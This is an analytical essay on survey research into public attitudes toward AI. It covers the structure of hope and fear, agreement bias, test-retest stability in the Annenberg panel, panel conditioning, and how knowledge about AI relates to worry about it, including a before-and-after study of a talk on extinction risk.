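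Later studies in several countries have found the same two leanings. Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, gave a Hungarian version of the scale to 704 people, mostly women and mostly from universities. The hopeful and fearful scores correlated at −0.35. Correcting for the unreliability of both scores, as Achen did with policy questions, changes the correlation to about −0.42, still far from the −1 expected if hope and fear were exact opposites. On average, people agreed that AI has many beneficial applications (4.1 out of 5) and, less firmly, that it is dangerous (3.4).

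The statement that AI systems make many errors fitted poorly, with a loading of only 0.13 on the fearful leaning, compared with 0.84 for "I find artificial intelligence sinister". Thinking that AI is unreliable evidently has little to do with being afraid of it.

The German telephone survey of June 2023 suggests that mixed feelings aren't confined to students. Cremaschi and colleagues estimate that 47% of people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier also feared it would become uncontrollable. Among those who strongly disagreed, the figure was 84%.

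Researchers haven't settled on how many leanings there are. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of AI attitude scales from 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-two had two dimensions, 9 had one, and 20 had between three and six. The number varies partly because the scales cover different topics. One scale for health care also has two dimensions, but they are effects on work and clinical benefits, so it doesn't support a division between hope and fear.

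Wording could also make hope and fear look more separate than they are. Some people tend to agree with any statement, so they score high on both hope and fear, which pulls the correlation up towards zero. If hope and fear were exact opposites, this agreement bias would have to account for about 29% of the reliable variation in the Hungarian scores to turn a correlation of −1 into −0.42 (0.29 − 0.71 = −0.42), which seems too much. Agreement bias also wouldn't easily explain why frequent use of AI correlated at 0.48 with hope but only −0.14 with fear, unless frequent users are unusually prone to agreeing with statements. Only 260 people answered the question about use, but the difference is large.

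### Fear and support for regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that perceived risk from AI was strongly correlated with support for restricting it among 1,099 American adults surveyed in 2023. A perceived-risk score, which combined answers about extinction and three other kinds of harm, correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and at 0.64 with support for banning some advanced AI. Demographic traits, political orientation and exposure to AI together explained only 6 to 8% of the variation in support for these policies. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised this to 20 to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

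All the statements about risk and bans were worded so that agreeing meant caution, so agreement bias could have produced some of the correlation. Suppose nobody has an opinion about AI and everyone guesses, but half the sample agrees with 80% of statements and the other half with 20%. Answers to any two statements will then correlate at 0.36, because guesses are uncorrelated only when everyone is equally likely to agree.

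Bullock and colleagues checked for this problem by testing whether a single factor accounted for more than half of the variation in all the answers. It accounted for 37%, which they considered reassuring but not conclusive. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a survey could pass the test even if agreement bias were the only thing connecting the answers. If that bias gave every statement a loading of 0.6, for example, one factor would account for only 36% of the variation (0.6²).

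Better evidence comes from one statement that they reversed. People rated "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" at 4.90 out of 7 on average, and the same statement with "oppose" at 3.40. Perfectly consistent answers would have put the second at 3.10, so people leaned only slightly towards agreeing with either version. Averages can hide big differences between individuals, so comparing the two policies provides a useful second check. The score for slowing AI combines three statements, and the reversed one cancels out the agreement bias in one of the others, so the bias should affect this score only a third as much as the score for bans. Yet perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI almost as well as it predicted support for bans. If perceived risk is equally related to both policies, agreement bias added only about 0.06 to the correlation of 0.64.

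In the German survey, fear predicted how strict people wanted the rules to be but hardly predicted whether they wanted any. Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a model in which arrows connect the questions, and the probability of each answer to a question depends on the combination of answers to the questions that point to it. A computer searched for the arrangement of arrows that best fitted the data, repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and kept the arrows that appeared often enough. The arrows don't prove what causes what, partly because the researchers ruled out some directions in advance.

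Among people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European Union's planned regulation wasn't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Most of the people judging the regulation had never heard of it, and their answers barely differed from those of people who had. So they weren't answering at random. They apparently applied a general fear of AI to an unfamiliar law, much as Sturgis and Smith think people do with invented ones.

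By contrast, the network implies that about 91% of the most fearful people and 88% of the least fearful wanted legal requirements for AI, so there was little disagreement for fear to predict.

The study's table of probabilities implies that fear of losing control accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether a person said the EU regulation was "not strict enough". The study also reports that this fear explains 87.7% of the variance in views on the regulation. That would be almost perfect constraint, but the figure can't be the share of differences between individuals.

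The survey also shows a second way that answering habits can make opinions look connected. Of the people who strongly agreed that AI content would become indistinguishable from human work, 50% strongly feared losing control of AI. So did 44% of those who strongly disagreed, but only 26% of the people in between. It's hard to see why opposite views of AI's abilities should lead to the same fear. More likely, some people prefer the ends of any scale, but the network still shows this as a link between two beliefs.

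### Different structures in different people

Researchers who fit a single network to the whole population assume that everyone's opinions are connected in the same way. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery*, tested this assumption using 4,788 American adults' answers to eight questions that Pew Research Center asked in 2024. They divided the respondents into five groups, each with its own network. Views on how much regulation AI needs were closely tied to confidence in government and industry to regulate it in three of the groups, which made up 60% of the sample, but not in a fourth, which made up 37%. In the last group, which made up 3%, answers had few connections of any kind.

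The five networks predicted answers with 25.8% less error than a single network did. But dividing people into five groups without giving each group its own network already reduced the error by 22.2%, so most of the gain came from differences in what the groups thought rather than in how their opinions were connected. From Rafe and Das's description, the method also appears to assign people to groups using all eight of their answers, including the one it then predicts, which would make any model with groups look more accurate than it is.

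The groups weren't very stable either. When Rafe and Das repeated the analysis on 20 resampled versions of the data, people's group assignments agreed with the original ones about 73% of the time, and on average only four groups appeared. The results are better evidence that constraint varies between people than that these five types exist.

### Values as predictors

People may also form opinions of AI from broader values they held before hearing of it. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just taken a course on AI. The survey took place in spring 2021, well before ChatGPT, and used four questions to measure each of four values: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology.

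Including these values in a model of the adults' answers raised the share of variation it explained from 8% to 20% for government regulation, and from 9% to 24% for careful management of AI. The answers were therefore related to people's values, but about four-fifths of the variation remained unexplained. Some of the improvement is also close to circular, because one of the statements about technology was "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", and agreeing with that is close to giving an opinion on AI.

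O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also asked about six uses of AI, from medical diagnosis to autonomous weapons. The public gave similar answers for all of them, while the students distinguished between them much more. The pattern remained after the researchers removed inattentive respondents. Very consistent answers can therefore be a sign that someone has only a general feeling about AI and applies it to every use. Someone who knows more may welcome AI in hospitals but oppose it in weapons, and so look less consistent.

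*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) is the largest study of values and AI. It uses provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. One question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 12% of people said they had never heard of AI, and of those who chose a side, 57% said it was good.

The best predictor of whether people thought AI was good or bad was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. This question was among the ten most useful predictors in at least half of the test runs in 20 of the 24 countries, and no other question met that standard in more than five. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, a model using 287 pieces of information correctly identified which was which 77% of the time. Without the question about science, it was right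 75% of the time, so other answers provide much of the same information.

Flanders and Nungsari then sorted everyone into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share who thought AI was good ranged from 49% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62% among "secular private-choice individualists". Three other religious groups were at 60 or 61%, so the difference isn't simply between religious and secular people. Group membership accounted for just 0.7% of the variation in views. That is compatible with a 13-point range, because even if half the sample had been in the lowest group and half in the highest, membership would have accounted for only 1.7%.

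Flanders and Nungsari connect this result to Converse's argument that ordinary people's beliefs are loosely organised. It shows that there are no large camps of people whose values determine their view of AI. But it understates how well values predict that view, because sorting people into 11 groups discards most of the survey's information about them. The full model did much better than chance. The analysis was also exploratory. Other ways of forming the groups moved many people between them, though the groups never explained much more than 1% of the variation.

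The remaining differences may come from guessing, but they could also come from mixed feelings or from experiences that a survey of values would miss, such as losing a job to AI. With only one question about AI, the data can't separate these explanations.

### Designs that could separate opinion from habit

Answers to survey questions can be related just because the questions are close together. In the World Values Survey, the question about science is number 118 and the one about AI is number 121, so someone who has just praised science may feel some pressure to answer the AI question consistently. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found that 18 Eurobarometer questions on AI and digital technology formed three distinguishable blocks: general attitudes, effects and use. The blocks largely follow the order of the questionnaire, so people may have connected those subjects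 themselves or just answered neighbouring questions similarly.

Reversed wording can correct correlations for agreement bias, just as it can correct a poll's totals. Suppose a pollster asks everyone whether they fear losing control of AI. The pollster then asks half of them whether they agree that labs should need a licence for their most powerful systems, and the other half whether they agree that labs should be free to release them without one. If both versions are scored so that a high number means support for licensing, agreement bias will raise the correlation between fear and support in the first half and lower it by the same amount in the second. If the correlations are 0.60 and 0.40, the correlation that comes from people's opinions is the average, 0.50, and the bias shifts each result by 0.10. With 1,000 people in each half, the difference between the two correlations would have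 a margin of error of about 0.07. The reversed statement should avoid words like "not", because people who overlook them would also lower the second correlation.

Reversing a statement won't remove the effect of a respondent's mood, the day's news or the previous question. To check for these effects, the pollster could ask some people about losing control in March and about licensing in April, and ask others about both on the same day. If the correlation is nearly as strong when the questions are a month apart, it probably comes from lasting opinions. The pollster should still reverse some statements, because people who tend to agree with statements will probably still do so a month later. A few questions on unrelated subjects should also be added to identify people who always choose the ends of the scale.

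People's answers about AI may be loosely connected because they have no opinion or because they have several that conflict. To tell which, a pollster could ask about hope and fear separately, ask for the reasons behind each, and repeat the questions some weeks later. A woman torn between hope for better cancer treatment and fear of losing control of AI should report strong hope and strong fear both times, for similar reasons. Her answers should also be easier to predict when the questions ask about AI in hospitals or weapons rather than AI in general. Someone with no opinion should show neither pattern.

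## Whether the same person gives the same answer months later

In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier. The later survey's margin of error is 1.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But individuals may have changed their answers even if the total held steady. The table shows three ways in which 100 people could produce Pew's figures.

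| | Concerned both years | Only in 2025 | Only in 2026 | Neither year | Changed answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone is steady | 49 | 1 | 3 | 47 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Many people switch | 40 | 10 | 12 | 38 | 22 | 0.56 |
| Answers are unrelated | 26 | 24 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 0 |

In every row, the number of people who are more concerned than excited is 50 in 2025 and 52 in 2026. The last column gives the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's answers in the two years.

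### The Annenberg panel

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has published this correlation for four questions about AI. It interviewed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,241 of them (93%) again between 16 June and 19 July. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.64 for their forecasts of AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years and 0.55 for their views on building new data centres in their area.

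Forecasts of AI's impact were almost as steady as people's reports of their own experience with AI. Answers on how often people had used AI in the past month correlated at 0.66, and answers on how much they had heard about it at 0.56. Some people had changed their habits, and others probably found it hard to choose between "a few times" and "many times", so the 0.66 doesn't mean that people don't know whether they use AI.

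The 0.64 correlation is based on 1,089 of the 1,241 people, apparently because Annenberg left out anyone who answered "not sure" in either interview. If the missing 12% had been made to choose and had guessed at random, with their answers as spread out as everyone else's, the correlation would have been about 0.56 (0.88 × 0.64). That is close to the figure for data centres, which includes all 1,241 people because nobody was recorded as unsure. So the forecasts may look steadier than the views on data centres mainly because people without a forecast could answer "not sure".

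Converse's model assumes that people either hold a fixed view or guess. If that were true of everyone who gave a forecast twice, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that about 36% were guessing. The share of guessers would be lower if some people with a real view had also misread the question or wavered between neighbouring answers.

Some people did change their minds about data centres. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while forecasts of AI's impact and views on regulation hardly moved. Among the people interviewed twice, opposition rose 12.5 points. Other pollsters found the same trend. Gizmodo's *Americans Are Starting to Really Hate Data Centers* reports that opposition in Heatmap Pro's polls rose from 42% to 71% in nine months. Washington Examiner's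 *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports polls in which opposition to a data centre within three miles of people's homes rose from 28% in January to 41% in July.

A shift like this lowers the correlation only if it affects some people more than others. If everyone had moved one step towards opposition, people would have kept their positions relative to each other and the correlation would not have changed.

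Annenberg also asked twice whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It published no correlation for this question, but its results allow a rough estimate of how many people switched. Among those interviewed twice, the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +7.1. This means a standard error of about 1.9 points. The more people switch in either direction, the larger that error becomes:

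share who switched ≈ effective sample size × (standard error)² + (average change)²

If the survey's overall design effect of 1.67 also applies to changes in answers, weighting reduces the 1,241 people to an effective sample of about 743. The estimated share who switched is then 743 × 0.019² + 0.034², or about 27%. Roughly 15% of people moved to "too little" and 12% moved away from it. If answers in spring and summer had been unrelated, about 44% would have switched.

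The same calculation gives 26% for opposition to data centres, with 19% starting to oppose them and 7% stopping. About as many people changed their answer on regulation, but those changes nearly cancelled out. A different design effect could put both estimates nearer a fifth or a third, but either way, the two-thirds of Americans who want more regulation aren't entirely the same people from one season to the next.

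### Error or a change of mind

When people answer the same question twice, correcting for measurement error means dividing the correlation between their answers by the question's reliability. For the question on AI's impact, the uncorrected correlation between spring and summer was 0.64. If the question's reliability is 0.8, the correlation between people's true opinions was 0.64/0.8 = 0.80. If its reliability is 0.7, the figure is 0.91. For data centres, the same two reliabilities give 0.69 and 0.79.

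If errors in the two interviews are unrelated, the reliability of the question on AI's impact can't be below 0.64, because the corrected correlation would then exceed 1. There is little other evidence. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports how consistently people rated 13 statements about how critically they use AI. Over two weeks, single statements scored between 0.36 and 0.64 on a measure similar to a correlation, and scores on the whole scale correlated at 0.65. These statements concern habits rather than fears, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that people's answers to a single question about AI can change a lot within two weeks, before many of them have had reason to change their minds.

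Separating error from lasting changes of mind takes at least three interviews, and Annenberg has done two. If it asked the same people again four months later, their second and third answers might also correlate at 0.64. In that case, a correlation of 0.64 between the first and third answers would point to error alone, and 0.41 to lasting changes alone. A correlation of 0.51 would mean that the question's reliability is 0.8 and that true opinions correlate at 0.8 over each four-month gap. The calculation still wouldn't show whether the error came from the question or the person, which is one reason Freeder and colleagues avoid such calculations.

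### How steady other opinions are

Correlations usually fall as the gap between interviews grows, so the fairest comparisons with Annenberg's figures cover a few months. Freeder and colleagues report that in a 1976 American panel with short gaps, answers to single questions on economic policy correlated at 0.56 on average. Party identification is much steadier, even over years. In a German online panel, the correlation for a nine-question score of populist attitudes fell between the two, but the panel's members were more interested in politics than the public, so their answers were probably steadier than the public's would be.

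| Question or score | Time between interviews | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Party identification, United States | Up to four years | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Populist attitudes, Germany | A few months | 0.71 |
| AI's impact on the United States | Four months | 0.64 |
| Populist attitudes, Germany | Three and a half years | 0.59 |
| Single economic policy questions, United States | Months, in 1976 | 0.56 |
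| Data centres in people's own area | Four months | 0.55 |
| Single economic policy questions, United States | Four years, 1972 to 1976 | 0.43 |

Opinions about AI are therefore about as steady as opinions on taxes and health insurance were in the 1970s. This should reassure people who think most Americans have real views on economic policy, but Freeder and colleagues consider correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 only slightly better than weak.

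Freeder and colleagues found the steadiest views among people who knew where the parties stood, but on most issues, those who knew their party's position and disagreed with it gave answers that fluctuated widely. The exceptions included abortion, women's rights and legalising marijuana, on which people could hold steady views against their own party. People who agree with their party may give steady answers because they follow its line or because they chose the party for its position on the issue, and Freeder and colleagues don't claim to know which is more common.

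Few people have a familiar party line on AI to return to, so a correlation of 0.64 suggests that feelings about AI may be more like views on marijuana than views on tax. People's own experience with AI may also keep their answers stable. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, and the gap remained after allowing for party, age, education and other traits. Opposition to data centres barely varied with AI use.

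Averaging answers to more questions about AI might improve the stability of some people's scores more than others'. When Freeder and colleagues combined answers to 25 economic questions, people's 1992 and 1996 scores correlated at 0.86 among the fifth who knew most about politics, but at only 0.52 among the fifth who knew least.

### Do people who change their answer stay changed?

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined whether people who change their answers keep the new ones. It used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that interviewed each panel of people three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. As in Converse's test, people who have really changed their minds should keep their new answer in the third interview, while people who strayed briefly are as likely to go back to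 the old one as to keep the new one.

For example, interviewers asked 2,259 people three times whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Between the first two interviews, 257 people changed their answer. If no change had been lasting, about 129 of them would have repeated the new answer in the third interview by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change.

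That is probably too low, because some of the 129 could also have changed their minds for good. If everyone with a lasting change kept the new answer and half of the others did too, there would still be only 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample (37 + 220/2 = 147).

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40% of the 183 questions. They conclude that most adults have settled leanings and that most changes in their answers are temporary or due to error. But a settled leaning needn't be a firm opinion, since someone who says yes six times out of ten, depending on his mood, also has one.

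Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, extended the analysis to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that most answers reflect leanings formed before adulthood. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes part of this. It finds that people change in lasting ways as they age, but that these changes are small compared with the differences between people, and that answers fluctuate a good deal from year to year.

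There are good reasons to expect more lasting change in opinions about AI. Few of today's adults can have formed a view of chatbots in childhood, although they may have formed one of technology in general. Kiley and Vaisey also found more lasting change when the thing people were judging had changed. The clearest case was confidence in the executive branch. In the panel where a new president took office between the first two interviews, people's second answers predicted their third answers far better than their first answers did. People also made more lasting changes than usual on gay rights, which received much publicity while political leaders were changing their positions.

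AI has changed about as visibly as the presidency did. If someone dismissed the danger in 2023 and worries about it in 2026, her two answers lower the test-retest correlation, though each may reflect a real opinion of the AI that existed when she gave it.

### Other panels on AI

No panel study seems to have published answers that the same people gave, at two different times, to a question about AI and human extinction. Gnambs, Griese and Zinn (2026) note that large panel studies have rarely covered AI. They offer a set of questions for such studies, but these are about AI in work, health care and education. LMU Munich's *Measuring attitudes towards AI* describes a general six-question scale, also designed for panel studies, with a version planned for a Dutch panel in late 2025.

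The largest panel study, *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three waves. People with consistently high political trust, especially in the European Union, were more positive about AI and less negative. A lasting trait couldn't predict answers that were pure guesswork, so this is indirect evidence that attitudes to AI are partly stable. It doesn't show how stable they are, and the conference abstract gives no test-retest correlations.

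A panel run from Tübingen, Germany, is better suited to separating error from change. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes an American sample surveyed six times, about every two months, between September 2024 and July 2025. This gives 15 pairs of surveys to compare. If answers correlate as strongly ten months apart as two months apart, most of the inconsistency is temporary. If the correlations fall steadily as the gap grows, people's opinions are drifting. The data are public, but the team is still analysing them.

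Repeated surveys don't always interview the same people. The British government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI interviewed different people in 2022 and 2023, according to *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom*, so it can show only changes in the totals. In *Monitor Digital Working Society*, Marcinkowski, Keller and colleagues (2026) report on the third of four survey waves in Germany. It had 1,647 participants in January 2026 and was the first to ask what regulation people wanted. They found broad support for government action on AI's effects on jobs and more mixed views on taxes and limits on economic freedom. They also see signs that attitudes are consolidating. That could be true of the public as a whole, but showing that individuals' views have become firmer would require comparing each person's answers across waves.

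### Who stays, and what repeated interviews do to them

People who find a subject boring are more likely to stop taking surveys about it, and their answers are probably the least steady. A panel that loses them will make the public's opinions look firmer than they are. WorkAI (2026), a study of Finnish workers, kept 68% of its original sample to the fourth wave. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's Tübingen panel was stricter, inviting people to its *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* because they had completed all five previous surveys and offering them $10 for finishing the sixth.

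Suppose 70% of a sample are interested in AI and their answers correlate at 0.70 over time, while the answers of the other 30% correlate at 0.30. If both groups' answers are equally spread out, the correlation for the whole sample is 0.58. If half of the uninterested people drop out, that correlation rises to 0.63, even though nobody's opinion has become steadier.

Annenberg lost only 7% of its sample between the two interviews. Even if all of them would have guessed, including them would have lowered the correlation between the two interviews' answers on AI's impact only from 0.64 to about 0.60. This estimate excludes people who refused to join the panel or left it before the spring.

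Being interviewed can also change the people who stay in a panel, an effect known as panel conditioning. A woman who has never thought about AI regulation might be asked about it in March, discuss it with her husband that evening and notice news about it in April. By June she has an opinion, and she may keep it for years. Her opinion is real, but because the interview helped create it, it is weak evidence of what people who were not interviewed think.

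*Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes* (Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas, 2024) looked for this effect in four waves of an Australian panel. If interviews helped people form opinions, their answers should have become more consistent from wave to wave. Across 33 questions, people were almost as likely to become less consistent as more consistent. The research company that owns the panel funded and conducted the study, so it had an interest in the result. The questions came from a survey of social cohesion, a subject on which many people would already have had views, so the interviews had less room to create opinions than they would on a subject like licensing frontier models.

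The Annenberg results show little sign of conditioning. If the spring interview had prompted people to follow AI more closely, more of them should have reported hearing about it by summer. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount went from 78% to 76%, and the share unsure about AI's impact barely fell, from 9% to 8%.

A better check is to ask new people the same questions in each wave. If they answer like the people interviewed before, the earlier interviews probably haven't changed the totals. Annenberg's summer survey included only 79 people who hadn't taken part in the spring, so a percentage based on their answers would have a margin of error of at least 11 points. A panel that asked about extinction and licensing three times would need several hundred new people in each wave to rule out a difference of even 6 or 7 points.

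## Whether knowing more about AI changes how worried people are

Most people can't pick out the right description of how a chatbot works. This matters for interpreting polls mainly if learning more would change their answers. If an informed public would be far more or far less worried about AI, current polls describe views that could change as soon as people learn more.

Researchers can compare how worried people are among those who already know different amounts about AI, and can use such comparisons to estimate what a well-informed public would think. They can also inform people and ask them again.

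### Users, quiz-takers and experts

"Knowing about AI" means different things in different studies. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) notes that researchers measure AI literacy with knowledge tests, self-ratings or practical projects. Many polls ask only how often people use AI.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who don't use AI expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. In spring, the figures were 46% and 34%. The groups are small enough that the gap could have widened by chance. It may also have widened because some people who had come to dislike AI stopped using it. Non-users rose from 16% to 21% of the public between the two surveys.

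Heavy users of AI and non-users were about equally worried about jobs and privacy. About 58% of non-users and 57% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for jobs, while 68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users expected it to be bad for privacy. They disagreed much more about benefits. In spring, 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Heavy users were almost as likely as non-users to want more regulation, with 63% saying the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users.

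Heavy users were more likely than non-users to be pessimistic about competition with China (45% to 37%), but only because more of them gave an opinion. Forty percent of non-users weren't sure, compared with 27% of heavy users. Among people who gave an opinion, 62% of each group were pessimistic.

Anthropic's survey of about 52,000 Americans did find a gap on jobs. Of the people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. But Anthropic asked which harms people felt personally concerned by, while Annenberg asked about AI's effect on employment in general, and someone can expect AI to destroy many jobs and still feel safe in her own.

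In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, worry about job loss was almost 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people who had not gone beyond high school. Graduates' work overlaps more with what AI can do, so the gap may have little to do with how well they understand AI.

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested knowledge directly in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. Of 301 online respondents, 64% expected people who know more about AI to be more enthusiastic about it. Across seven studies, the researchers mostly found that people who knew less were keener to use AI. They think these people find it magical that a machine can write a song or judge a joke, and that this awe makes them more eager to use it. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as checking facts, people who knew more were keener.

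In one of these studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question test and rated four fears about AI. Those who knew less were keener on AI and also more afraid of it, which makes sense if they were in awe of it. But the relationship with fear was weak. Each extra correct answer went with a drop in fear of 0.09 on a seven-point scale, which implies a correlation of about −0.11, so test scores accounted for only about 1% of the differences in fear. Of these studies, this one comes closest to relating tested knowledge to fear of catastrophe, but it isn't very close, because only one of the four fears was that AI "will turn against humans". The others were about people losing their humanity, becoming obsolete or losing touch with each other.

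Among specialists, the link between knowledge and worry depends on what they know about. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. He asked how well they knew terms from AI safety research, such as "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people). Of those who knew that term, 15% thought we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning.

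Field suggests that much scepticism about catastrophe comes from not knowing the safety literature. But people who are already worried could equally be more likely to read it. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied.

AI researchers seem less worried than the public. In the large survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, while the median American in the Rethink Priorities survey put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Those surveys differed in wording and date. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues made a fairer comparison, though on a narrower subject, in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions about AI systems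 that could feel and perceive. Among the public, 59% thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, as did 46% of the researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate them immediately, compared with 41% of researchers.

The two groups expected such systems to arrive at similar times. The median member of the public gave a 30% chance that they would exist by 2034, and the median researcher gave 25%. The public's greater caution therefore can't come from expecting them much sooner. Researchers may understand the technology better, but they have also chosen to spend their careers developing it.

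### How enthusiasm can look like the effect of knowledge

Much of the gap between users and non-users could exist even if using AI changed nobody's mind. Suppose half the population loves new technology. Among these enthusiasts, 20% expect AI to harm the country and 80% use it heavily. Among everyone else, 60% expect harm and 30% use it heavily.

Of every 100 people, 55 will then be heavy users (40 enthusiasts and 15 others), and 17 of those 55 (31%) will expect harm. Of the other 45 people, 23 (51%) will expect harm. These figures are close to Annenberg's summer result, even though nobody in the example learned anything from using AI.

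People in Anthropic's survey who used AI daily both at work and at home fit this explanation. Nearly two-thirds of them called themselves early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. They worried less than the public about every harm on the list, and Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to their outlook. Even so, 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of the public.

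The gap Annenberg found remained after adjusting for age, party, education and other traits, but the adjustment didn't include a measure of enthusiasm for technology. To learn whether using AI reduces worry, researchers would have to take a group of non-users, give a random half a chatbot subscription and a reason to use it, and compare how worried the two halves are a few months later.

### Estimating what an informed public would think

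Political scientists have a method for estimating how people would answer if they knew more. *Uninformed Votes* (Larry Bartels, 1996) applied it to six American presidential elections and estimated that incumbents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Althaus used the same method for policy opinions.

The method estimates how knowledge and traits such as gender, income and party relate to people's answers. It then predicts how each person would answer if they had the highest level of knowledge and their other traits stayed the same. It keeps uninformed people in the analysis because informed people aren't representative of everyone else.

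Suppose a pollster asks 500 women and 500 men whether they are very concerned about human extinction from AI, and tests what they know.

| | Well informed | Very concerned | Poorly informed | Very concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 70% | 400 | 60% |
| Men | 250 | 40% | 250 | 60% |

In this sample, 56% are very concerned. A simple model of the answers is:

share concerned = 0.60 − 0.20K + 0.30KW

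K is 1 for well-informed people and 0 for everyone else. W is 1 for women and 0 for men. To simulate an informed public, the pollster sets K to 1 for everybody. The model then predicts that 70% of women and 40% of men would be very concerned, or 55% overall. Knowledge would make women more worried and men less, but the overall share would hardly change. If the pollster had counted only the people who were already well informed, the share would have been 49%, because most of them are men.

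Real versions use many more traits and a finer measure of knowledge, but they share a serious weakness, which is that nobody assigns knowledge at random. Perhaps the 100 well-informed women read about AI because it already frightened them, and teaching the other 400 about it would not change their answers. In that case, if knowledge does reassure men, concern in an informed public would be 51%, not 55%. The survey data would be identical either way, so reanalysing the same answers could not reveal the mistake.

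For AI, the pollster would also have to decide what "informed" means. Judging by the experts Field studied, a test of machine learning knowledge and a test of AI safety knowledge could easily shift the estimate in opposite directions.

### Informing people and asking them again

Experiments can avoid the problem of who chooses to learn by assigning information at random. Field randomly gave his experts one of four short readings: three warnings about dangerous technology, two of them about AI, and an ordinary news article about AI misuse. Their views barely changed, whichever one they read. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, so he could easily have missed a modest effect, and the experts may have already heard the arguments.

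A longer event changed the views of people new to the topic. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

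| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people who said they knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as those who said they didn't. The pattern in the table fits the idea that new arguments have most effect on people who haven't heard them. It doesn't show that an informed public would be more worried, because the study had no comparison group and the participants had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's co-author was the main speaker and also helped write the study. A sceptical speaker given the same hour might have lowered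 the newcomers' estimates.

Deliberative polls try to give people a more balanced education. Organisers recruit a sample that resembles the public, survey it, and send out a briefing with arguments for and against a set of proposals. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) has run several of these polls with Meta on AI. The table shows some of the changes in the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

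| Country and year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Germany, 2023 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| India, 2024 | 71.3% | 83.1% |
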